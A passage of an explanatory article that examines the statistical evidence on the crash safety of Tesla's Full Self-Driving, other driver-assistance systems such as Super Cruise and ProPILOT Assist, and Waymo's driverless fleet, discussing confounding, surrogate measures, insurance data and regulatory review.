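The result changes little with the mix of roads used, and the advantage is 1.9 times with the manual drivers' mix. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.51 is about 0.46 to 0.56. The result is almost the same for minor collisions, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but no restraint fires. There were 1,153 of these with the system on, compared with an expected 2,428.

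These disclosures address several of Koopman's objections. They compare Teslas with other Teslas and use the same sensors to define a collision in both groups, which removes the confusion between airbag and tow-away crashes. The dashboard also defines highways as limited-access roads, which excludes the more dangerous state highways that worried Koopman.

His objection about deaths still applies, because Tesla reports none. He also knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data because the car was too badly damaged.

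### What else could account for a factor of two

As Tesla acknowledges, the fleet comparison controls for road class but not for conditions such as traffic, weather and light. The bias formula shows how strong such factors would have to be. Suppose automation has no effect, and some hidden condition makes a mile five times as risky. If that condition makes up 5% of engaged miles and 34% of manual ones, the apparent ratio is:

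[1 + 4 × 0.05] ÷ [1 + 4 × 0.34] = 1.20 ÷ 2.36 = 0.51

This would erase the remaining advantage. It is hard to think of one condition that is so dangerous, covers a third of manual driving and almost never occurs with the system on. But several milder conditions together could have the same effect. Two unrelated conditions that each triple the risk would be enough if each were present in 10% of engaged miles and 34% of manual miles. Heavy traffic and darkness might be two such conditions, but Tesla has not published their shares of engaged and manual miles.

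A large harm is harder to reconcile with the data. If switching the system on raised major collisions by 50%, selection would have to make the system look about three times as safe as it was to produce a ratio of 0.51.

Collision rates can differ greatly between continents without any automation. On European highways, people driving Teslas manually with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, while the rate with Full Self-Driving on North American highways was 0.118. Across all four road classes, the miles driven with Full Self-Driving engaged would be expected to produce 435 collisions at European manual rates, compared with 752.5 at North American manual rates. The European manual rate is therefore 42% lower, even after standardising for road class, while switching on the automation in North America appears to lower the rate by 49%. Tesla presents the comparison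 as a success for its system, which had a lower rate than European drivers despite operating on more dangerous roads. The comparison also shows that road class is a poor guide to how dangerous the driving is.

The cars and their owners differ too. All the engaged miles come from cars with Hardware 4, while the manual miles come from every Tesla with active safety features, including older models and cars whose owners never use Full Self-Driving. Tesla's study of lane changes includes only Hardware 4 cars whose owners have enabled the system. Tesla could apply the same restriction to its analysis of major collisions, which would remove many of the differences between cars and some of those between owners.

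The lane-change results may overstate the benefit of automation. On highways, Tesla counted eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with the system on and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a reduction of 99%, compared with 52% for minor collisions on highways overall. Automation may be especially good at changing lanes, but people also change lanes in emergencies, when a collision is already likely. And if Tesla classifies a lane change by who finishes it, a collision that began under automation would count as manual when the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact.

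Tesla's five-second attribution window avoids that problem in the fleet data, but Koopman prefers 30 seconds. A longer window would erase the advantage only if about 350 of the manual collisions happened between five and 30 seconds after a handover, which seems unlikely because that is nearly as many as the 382 already counted. But moving even 75 collisions would raise the ratio from 0.51 to 0.61. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the count for both windows.

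The best evidence that the software itself affects collision rates comes from comparing 2024 with 2025. In the same ten months of 2024, there were 106 major collisions with the system on, against 158 expected from that year's manual rates, a standardised ratio of 0.67. The ratio fell to 0.51 in 2025. On local access roads in 2024 there was no advantage, with 14 collisions against an expected 13.8. If owners chose when to use the system similarly in both years, selection cannot explain the change. Tesla attributes the improvement to better software. However, engaged mileage grew about 4.5-fold, so many of the 2025 miles may have come from new users or from people using the system in new places. The improvement was also confined to roads other than highways. On highways, the rate rose by 17%, which could be chance.

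### Emergency braking and hard braking

Tesla also reports surrogate measures, which count events other than crashes that are supposed to indicate danger. These events are frequent enough to give precise rates quickly. Automatic emergency braking, for example, activated more than 67,000 times with Full Self-Driving on in the ten months when 382 major collisions occurred. Tesla argues that each activation marks a situation with a real risk of a crash, so fewer activations mean fewer near misses.

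The trouble is that activations and collisions do not fall together.

| Road class, North America, 2025 | Reduction in emergency braking | Reduction in major collisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highway | 73% | 45% |
| Arterial | 80% | 69% |
| Urban collector | 81% | 50% |
| Local access | 84% | 40% |

Local access roads show the largest reduction in emergency braking and the smallest reduction in collisions. On those roads, manual drivers had one major collision for every 344 emergency braking activations, while drivers with the system on had one for every 94. Because an activation does not indicate the same collision risk in both modes, comparing activation rates exaggerates the benefit.

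One likely reason is that the automation keeps its distance and brakes early, so it avoids many close calls that would rarely have led to a crash. Another possible reason is that it sometimes fails to detect an obstacle. If emergency braking relies on the same cameras, it will miss the obstacle too, and the car will crash without an activation. Former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen footage in which cars using the system didn't brake before an impact.

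Hard braking as a measure has a similar weakness. Tesla counts every time a car slows at 3 metres per second squared or more. With the system on, it finds 58% fewer such events on highways and 81% fewer on other roads. Frequent hard braking can be a sign of tailgating or late reactions, but some of it reflects an impatient driving style. Braking hard is also sometimes the right response, and a car that hit a pedestrian without slowing down would add nothing to the count.

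Figures from Australia and New Zealand show how much surrogate measures can differ from crash rates. techAU (2026) reports Tesla's data for the year to 16 September 2026, covering 160 million kilometres with the system on and 2.4 billion driven manually. With the system on, hard braking was 90% less frequent and emergency braking 66% less frequent, but major and minor collisions combined were only 40% less frequent. Tesla did not split these figures by road type. If easier roads exaggerate the system's benefit there as much as they do in North America, the reduction in collisions would be nearer 26%.

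techAU treats a discount from the insurer Zurich for owners who use the system as confirmation that it is safer. An insurer only needs to know that such owners make fewer claims, though. The discount would make just as much sense if careful people were more likely to use the system.

Surrogates such as emergency-braking rates are most useful where too few miles have been driven to count collisions. In Europe, Tesla's evidence came from its own engineering drivers, whom it had trained to intervene as little as possible. Their emergency-braking rates were at least 70% below those of ordinary manual drivers on highways, arterials and urban collectors. On local access roads their rate was slightly higher, at 683 activations per million miles against 654 for manual drivers. The 683 figure is based on only 37 activations in 54,000 miles, so the true rate could be well above or below the manual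 one, but the result is still a reason for caution about streets where pedestrians and cyclists are common.

### What regulators did with the figures

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) explains that this article allows exemptions for new technologies that do not fit existing rules. Other member states can recognise the Dutch approval individually, or the EU can extend it to all of them.

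Tesla used its disputed American statistics in this campaign, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, published in June 2026. The company sent RDW a link to its safety report in 2024. Soon after the Dutch approval, it claimed in slides sent to Swedish regulators that cars using the system went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

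The estimate is roughly six-sevenths of annual US road deaths, the share one would get if every vehicle in the country became seven times safer. Researchers told Reuters that the estimate would require replacing even freight trucks and motorcycles with Teslas. It also depends on deaths falling in proportion to crashes.

RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics" and carries out its own tests on tracks and public roads. It also said it had audited all the data Tesla collected during testing. Tesla says RDW spent several months helping to check the collision data in the dashboard, including looking for duplicates and confirming whether the system had been on. Such an audit can make the counts more trustworthy, but it cannot make engaged and manual miles comparable. Checking records against telemetry also will not reveal a crash if the car sent no telemetry.

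The European road tests were too small to establish a collision rate. Tesla's engineering drivers covered about a million miles with no collisions "due to FSD performance". Manually driven Teslas in Europe average 0.28 major collisions per million miles, so they would have about a 75% chance of having none over that distance. Tesla's wording also seems to allow for collisions that it blamed on something else, which a measure of the driver and the automation together would have to include.

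Tesla also tested the system repeatedly on fixed routes in six European cities. It recorded results by weather and time of day, which it says partly makes up for the factors missing from its fleet data. But the tests measured how often the safety driver had to step in, and included no manual driving for comparison. Drivers intervened at 2.5% of traffic lights and 7% of stop signs, either for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. Tesla classified none of these failures as safety-critical. The failures suggest that the software still needed a human to keep it within the law, which is consistent with its approval as driver assistance.

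Experience since the approval is more informative. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reports that, by June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads with the system on, "without any relevant incidents" according to the Dutch authorities. At the European rate for manual driving, about four major collisions would be expected over that distance, with less than a 2% chance of none. The record is encouraging if "relevant" covers every crash that fires an airbag, although Dutch roads may be safer than the European average. It is much weaker evidence about the driver and the system together if the word covers only crashes that officials blamed on the software.

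Outsiders have little chance of finding out. Reuters later reported that European regulators were keeping safety data on the system secret under pressure from Tesla.

Manufacturers in the United States do not need approval before they release driver assistance, so no regulator had to accept or reject their safety figures. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims in May, the agency referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then wrote to NHTSA that Tesla's statistics appeared "misleading and incomplete" (letter published by Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether the agency had evaluated the claims or requested the underlying crash data, and set a deadline of 7 July (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data*, 2026). They also urged the agency to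 strengthen its reporting rules. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

The EU had not decided on the Dutch request by early December 2026. Its committee of national vehicle experts discussed the request in June and October without voting, and the agenda for 15 December lists it "with possible vote". Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister supports approval. France has said it will not authorise the system in its present form.

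The public disagreements have mostly been about speeding and driver attention, not collision rates. Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, and France raised similar concerns. The Danish road authority expects that if the EU rejects the request, the Dutch approval and every national approval that relies on it will lapse after six months.

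## Cars with the feature compared with cars without it

Researchers can avoid disputes over handovers by comparing all the miles driven in cars that have supervised automation with all the miles driven in similar cars without it. This comes closer to measuring what the driver and the automation do together. The manufacturer only needs to tell researchers which cars have the system.

Buyers choose their own equipment, so drivers with the feature may differ from drivers without it in ways that affect crash rates. In Cicchino's data on the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, drivers under 25 ran into the car ahead about 2.5 times as often per mile as those aged 25 to 64, and men did so 1.4 times as often as women. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, but they rarely know how cautious the owners are.

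This comparison also dilutes any effect of the system, because the system cannot prevent crashes while it is off. Cicchino reports that owners never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used the system for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Cicchino also calculates that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 happened on interstates and were of the kinds that highway automation might prevent. A perfect system that drivers used for half their interstate miles could therefore prevent about 3% of all crashes.

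### Insurance claims

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) compares claims for BMW and Mini cars over about 8 million insured vehicle years. One insured vehicle year is one car insured for a year, or two cars insured for six months each.

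The table shows how claim frequency differed from that of cars without the equipment.

| Equipment | Damage to other people's property | Damage to the insured car | Injuries to other people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warnings and automatic emergency braking | −12.8% | −7.0% | −18.9% |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −6.7% | −25.9% |
| All of these, plus lane centring | −25.0% | −8.6% | −31.0% |

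Adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control makes it supervised automation, but this barely changed the number of claims for damage to other people's property. Injury claims were another five percentage points lower, but the 25.9% figure was not statistically significant, so the difference is weak evidence. The large drop in property claims with adaptive cruise control is also hard to interpret, because those cars had better emergency braking too, which is why Cicchino abandoned her analysis of rear-end crashes in BMWs.

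HLDI found much the same for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Cars with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, according to IIHS (2024). Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's supervised automation, reduced these claims further.

Claims data include many minor crashes that are never reported to the police, but they do not show where a crash happened. If a system worked well on highways, thousands of parking-lot scrapes in the data could hide its benefit.

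### Police reports on the same cars

Cicchino's 2024 study covered the crashes in which a benefit was most likely to appear. It used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 of crashes on interstates and other limited-access highways. It included only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle in front, or unintentionally left its lane and ran off the road or sideswiped another vehicle.

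HLDI used odometer readings from inspections, services and sales to estimate the distance driven, which is the denominator of the crash rates. It calculated the distance cars travelled per day for each combination of state, equipment, model year, and driver's age and sex, then multiplied by the number of days the cars were insured. Cicchino analysed the crash rates with negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. The regression gives a rate ratio for each piece of equipment while holding the other factors constant.

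The next table compares cars that had supervised automation with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature. That feature was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the other crashes. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Cars and crash type | Rate ratio on highways | Rate ratio on roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---:|---:|
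| Nissan Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW and Mini, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On highways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds than Rogues without it. Cicchino included slow roads as a negative control because drivers seldom use the system on them. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had an even larger advantage on these roads, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. Cicchino notes that it would have been easy to look only at the highway results and conclude that the system was working.

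Headlights may be part of the explanation. On highways in the dark, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone, while the difference in daylight was much smaller. Nissan's marketing materials suggested that the cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. But according to IIHS, headlights it rates "acceptable" reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with those it rates "poor". That is too little to explain the whole gap, and headlights would explain even less of the difference in rear-end crashes, since a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead.

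The slow-road check has a weakness of its own, which Cicchino acknowledges. Her mileage figures cover all roads together, so she had to divide both highway crashes and slow-road crashes by total miles. People who commute on highways have more reason to pay for ProPILOT Assist. Suppose its owners did 40% of their miles on highways and other Rogue owners did 30%. Treating the slow roads as typical of all non-highway driving, the corrected rear-end ratios would be:

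highways: 0.74 × 30 ÷ 40 = 0.56

other roads: 0.57 × 70 ÷ 60 = 0.67

The advantage would now be larger on highways, as it should be if the system prevents crashes. But if both groups of owners drove the same mix of roads, the opposite conclusion would be possible. Dividing the highway ratio by the slow-road ratio, to remove whatever made these cars safer everywhere, gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30, which would mean the system caused 30% more rear-end crashes on highways. The confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.0, so the increase could easily be due to chance. We can't tell from the Rogue data whether ProPILOT Assist helps or harms.

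The BMW result is equally hard to interpret. If drivers used the system for a fifth of their highway miles and it prevented half of the lane departures on those miles, the expected ratio would be 0.90, almost exactly what Cicchino found. But the interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with a system that has no effect.

The method can detect a large effect. In the same regression, Rogues with only emergency braking, which normally stays on, had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on highways than Rogues without it.

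David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is reasonable advice for car buyers, who should not pay for a safety benefit that nobody has demonstrated. But it slightly overstates the evidence, because a modest benefit or harm while the system is on would be very hard to detect in these data. Cicchino also cautions that both systems were early designs that no longer represent what Nissan and BMW sell.

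### Eight crashes with Super Cruise

Dilution can be severe, as with General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped highways. *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had the same crash-avoidance features but no Super Cruise. General Motors paid for the study and employed three of its five authors.

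The analysis began with 2,351 police-reported crashes from 12 states. Of these, 276 happened on roads where Super Cruise works and were of a type the analysis could use, and 18 of the 276 involved a car with the system. Eleven of those 18 were crashes that Super Cruise might plausibly affect. General Motors could determine in eight cases whether the system was on, and it was on at or near the time of one crash. Owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their driving on compatible motorways, so if the system made no difference to crash risk, it would be expected to be on in about 1.4 of the eight crashes.

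Leslie and colleagues had no mileage for compatible roads, so they also tried a method called quasi-induced exposure, which uses one type of crash to stand in for miles. A car that spends more time on the highway has more chances to be hit from behind, and that should depend mostly on other drivers. The comparison is therefore:

odds ratio = (sideswipes ÷ times struck from behind, with Super Cruise) ÷ (the same, without it)

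For sideswipes, the ratio was 1.85, or 85% more with Super Cruise, but the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 5.44. Using crashes on other roads as the stand-in for exposure lowered the ratio to 1.07, which suggests that these cars had more sideswipes everywhere. For crashes into the vehicle ahead, the ratio was about 0.6, with an even wider confidence interval. The method would also give misleading results if the automation changed how often other people ran into the car. For example, a system that braked sharply for no reason would cause more rear impacts, which the formula would count as extra exposure, making the system look safer.

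Leslie and colleagues rightly say only that they found no evidence of a difference, since their study could have missed a real one. They calculated that a study would need 14,542 relevant crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if Super Cruise prevented 20% of such crashes while it was on, drivers used it for 20% of their miles on compatible roads, and a quarter of the cars in the study had it. If drivers used it for all of those miles, 562 crashes would be enough. The largest group in the study's tests had 73.

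### The 40% fall that depended on missing miles

Researchers can avoid many of the differences between buyers by following the same cars before and after they receive a feature. NHTSA could do this when it investigated Autopilot after Joshua Brown's death, because Tesla had added Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, to many existing cars through a software update. In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after Autosteer was installed. The calculation covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. Bloomberg's headline that day was "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes".

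NHTSA did not publish the crash or mileage data behind the figure. Quality Control Systems Corporation, a data-analysis firm in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. NHTSA argued that releasing the data could harm Tesla's competitive position. The government gave the firm the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

| What the data showed about a car's mileage | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
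|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings some time before and some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading only after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No installation reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

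NHTSA divided total crashes by total miles. Before Autosteer, there were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles, or 1.33 per million miles. Afterwards, there were 192 in 235.9 million miles, or 0.81 per million, a fall of 39%.

But for 14,260 cars, NHTSA treated unknown mileage before Autosteer as zero while still counting 15 crashes from that period, which inflated the earlier crash rate. For another 8,881 cars, it left out the miles driven between the last mileage reading before installation and the first one after. These came to about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the miles it did count before installation. Splitting them evenly between the two periods would shrink the overall fall in the crash rate from 39% to 21%. Assigning them all to the earlier period would turn the fall into a 17% rise, even without adding any miles for the 14,260 cars.

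Quality Control Systems therefore looked at the 5,714 cars with complete mileage. Their rate rose from 0.76 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer to 1.21 after, an increase of 59%. This is weak evidence that Autosteer was dangerous, and the firm did not vouch for the data. These cars were only 13% of the total and may have been unusual. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available could never receive it, so its crash would be missing from the "before" count, making the later period look worse. Another bias favours Autosteer, because Tesla added emergency braking and collision warnings while some of the "before" miles were being driven.

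A control group would have helped with the second problem. Quality Control Systems points out that NHTSA could have asked for data on Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. If those cars' crash rate had fallen over the same period, Autosteer could not have caused the drop. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

HLDI's 2018 study of the Tesla Model S was more favourable to Autopilot. Quality Control Systems reports that enabling Autopilot was associated with a statistically significant 13% fewer claims for damage to the insured car, but had no significant effect on claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. If Autopilot had been preventing collisions between cars, we would also expect fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, so the study is weak support for Autopilot at best.

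### Newer cars

Recent claims studies are better evidence about crash avoidance than about supervised automation. HLDI (2025) examined Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 and found that more advanced bundles of features generally went with larger reductions in claims. Adaptive cruise control came in the same bundle as lane departure warning and automatic high beams, so the study cannot isolate its effect. The bundles also used lane departure prevention, which steers only when the car starts to drift, rather than continuous lane centring. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) presents the results as compounding benefits of such features. These results do not contradict the earlier findings on BMWs and Rogues.

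An analysis quoted in The Autopian linked adaptive cruise control to 8% more crashes, ordinary cruise control to 12% more, and lane keeping assistance to 19.1% fewer. Cars with and without such equipment can differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show that drivers pay less attention with cruise control on, though they might.

*Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, describes a follow-up on Super Cruise that uses data transmitted by 5,829 cars from model year 2021. Such data can show how much owners use the system and on which roads, which Cicchino could not observe. But if drivers still used Super Cruise for about 18% of their miles, a fleet of that size would probably have too few relevant crashes to reveal a modest effect.

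Tesla is in a much better position to run this kind of study. Many owners pay for Full Self-Driving by the month, so the company could compare the same cars' major collisions, over all their miles, before and after their owners subscribed. Owners who did not subscribe during those months would be the control group that NHTSA lacked. The result could still be biased if people tended to subscribe just before long highway trips, but Tesla could check for that in its mileage data.

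### What insurance discounts rest on

The best-known insurance discount for supervised automation is not independent evidence of safety, even though insurers have money at stake. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade launched a policy that charges about 50% less for each mile a Tesla drives with Full Self-Driving engaged (Insurance Journal, *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data*, 2026). Lemonade uses the car's data to determine which miles qualify.

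Lemonade (2026) explained the basis for the discount in a July presentation to insurance legislators. The policy was by then available in Arizona, Oregon, Indiana and Colorado. Under "The Data", the presentation cited Tesla's report of a roughly 50% reduction in crashes. The discount is therefore based on Tesla's comparison of engaged and manual miles, so anyone who cites both as evidence counts the same data twice.

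Lemonade's website breaks down Tesla's figures into a 52% reduction in crashes overall, 14% on highways and 63% on other roads. The highway figure is far below the 45% reduction in major collisions in Tesla's European submission, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods or types of crash. Lemonade gives the same 50% discount on every mile driven with the automation engaged. This could be sensible pricing, since highway miles have fewer crashes whoever is driving, but part of the discount would then be for the road and not for the automation.

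A discount on engaged miles may also change the behaviour that produced the original figures. Owners who now switch the system off in heavy rain would have a financial reason to leave it on, so the crash rate for engaged miles could rise without any change to the software. Lemonade will eventually see this in its claims. It pays for a customer's crashes whether the system was on or off, so comparing the total claims of Full Self-Driving users with those of similar Tesla owners who don't use it would give much better evidence of safety than the discount does.

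The insurer Zurich introduced its Australian discount in September 2026 through a programme called InsureMyTesla. The basis for the discount is unclear, because techAU cites no claims data from Zurich, only Tesla's crash figures from the same week.

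## Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

A driverless robotaxi avoids several problems that make supervised automation hard to measure. There is no handover, so researchers don't have to decide whether to attribute a crash seconds afterward to the human or the software. No driver takes over when the road looks difficult. The company also knows how far each car went and on which streets, and the car's sensors record minor collisions that a private owner might not report.

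Selection still affects the comparison, because the company chooses the cities, streets and weather in which its cars run. The data on human drivers are no better than before, since they still come from police files and official estimates of traffic. Most of the work in these studies goes into finding human driving that resembles what the robotaxis do.

Even "driverless" cars have some human help. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for information about a confusing situation, which Waymo says is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The company also decides when to suspend service. According to *Data*, a 2026 news report from Tucson, it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities that May to fix problems around construction sites. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects its whole operation, including remote help and decisions about when to drive, as well as its software.

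### Building a human benchmark

Scanlon, McMurry and three colleagues (2025), all of whom work for Waymo, explain in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* how to build a benchmark from public records. They used 2023 crash files and mileage for counties in and around Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta.

They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, to match how a fleet operator counts. They keep only passenger vehicles in traffic, which removes parked cars, heavy trucks and motorcycles. They estimate a vehicle's type from the local mix if its driver fled before the police could identify it. Because the mileage totals cover every kind of vehicle, they use federal figures to work out the passenger-vehicle share. Including every kind of vehicle in both the crashes and the mileage would make human drivers of passenger vehicles look about 5% safer than they are.

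Next they separate freeways from surface streets, which here means all other roads. A road's name is usually enough to classify it, but US Route 101 is a freeway in some places and an ordinary street in others. For roads like that, they check whether the crash happened within 400 metres of a mapped freeway. The distinction matters because injury crashes were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways. A benchmark that mixed the two would make a robotaxi look too safe if it drove on freeways, and not safe enough if it drove only on surface streets.

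Location matters about as much. On freeways, passenger vehicles were in fatal crashes 14 times per billion miles in Atlanta and five times in Phoenix. A robotaxi fleet that matched Atlanta's freeway rate while driving in Phoenix would have nearly three times the fatal crash rate of human drivers there.

The comparison also needs an outcome that driverless fleets and human drivers record in the same way. Scanlon and colleagues advise against using all police-reported crashes, partly because California doesn't require its state database to include those that only damaged property. They prefer injuries, airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths. For injuries, they raise the human count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. They don't adjust the count of serious injuries, although police miss some of those too, so human drivers look safer than they are. In San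 Francisco, the health department found no police report for 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants in hospital records.

Waymo also standardises the human crash rate by location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. It weights the human rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

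In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon of Waymo, Teoh of IIHS and their colleagues turn practices like these into fifteen recommendations for studies of automated fleets. The list grew out of a two-day meeting in January 2024 with participants from universities, insurers and automated-vehicle companies, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). Waymo therefore helped write the rules by which others will judge it, but the rules are sensible and some rule out common ways of exaggerating. One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Adding 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate of a fleet that starts at 250,000, but cuts the rate by only a quarter for one that starts at 750,000.

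### What IIHS found

The best study from outside the industry is by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It compares them with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas over roughly the same period, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

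Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding unreported ones to the human count. All three read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, they judged 25 reportable and 39 possibly reportable, and counted all 64.

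Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 per million miles

human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.06 per million miles

The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The result depends on which crashes Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, but only a large error would reverse it. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. Waymo would match that rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. They checked the federal reports for mentions of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged unreportable. Adding back 16% of the 308 would still leave Waymo 44% below the human rate.

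Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (4% in IIHS's press statement), but Waymo had only two crashes there.

San Francisco's result probably looks worse for Waymo than it should, because of the gap in California's records. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there, compared with 29% in Phoenix, as we would expect if many damage-only crashes were missing from the file. For injury crashes alone, the results are similar across the cities, with Waymo's rate 81% lower in Phoenix, 77% lower in Los Angeles and 76% lower in San Francisco. These figures come from only 14 Waymo crashes, so the similarity could be partly luck.

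Waymo's cars and the human drivers in the comparison did not drive on quite the same streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human crashes, though police files lacked a speed limit for almost a quarter of the human ones. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for both groups, so Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this difference. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, 41% against 27%. Waymo reports that human crash rates are higher late at night, which suggests that a human benchmark matched by hour would be higher. But some of those late-night crashes involve drunk or exhausted drivers, whose high crash rate does not mean the streets are harder for a computer.

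Empty cars also make Waymo's injury record look better, because a crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk. The Waymo had no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes, but the effect on the injury rate is modest. If crashes of unknown severity count as injuries, Waymo's injury rate was about 75% below the human rate. It would have been about 66% below if crashes with empty Waymos had hurt people as often as crashes with occupied ones.

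The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Goodall's model driver, who is sober and attentive, crashes about a third less often than average. Compared with this driver, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to about 52%.

In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". That seems right for Waymo in these cities. IIHS could not calculate a rate for other companies because none of them published their mileage.

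### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. The table compares the number of crashes the human benchmark predicts over that distance with about how many Waymo had, whoever was at fault. The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo reports.

| Outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
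|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The airbag figure is the most useful check on the other figures. It needs no correction for unreported injuries, and a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars cannot explain the result.

Waymo and IIHS disagree about the benchmark, which is how often human drivers injure someone. The next table gives injury crashes per million miles.

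| City | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, by its own count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries explains nearly all of the difference between Waymo's benchmarks and IIHS's. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true number is 1.47 times the recorded one, and Waymo's benchmarks are 1.47 and 1.44 times IIHS's. The correction is fair because Waymo also counts minor injuries in its own crashes that IIHS would have screened out.

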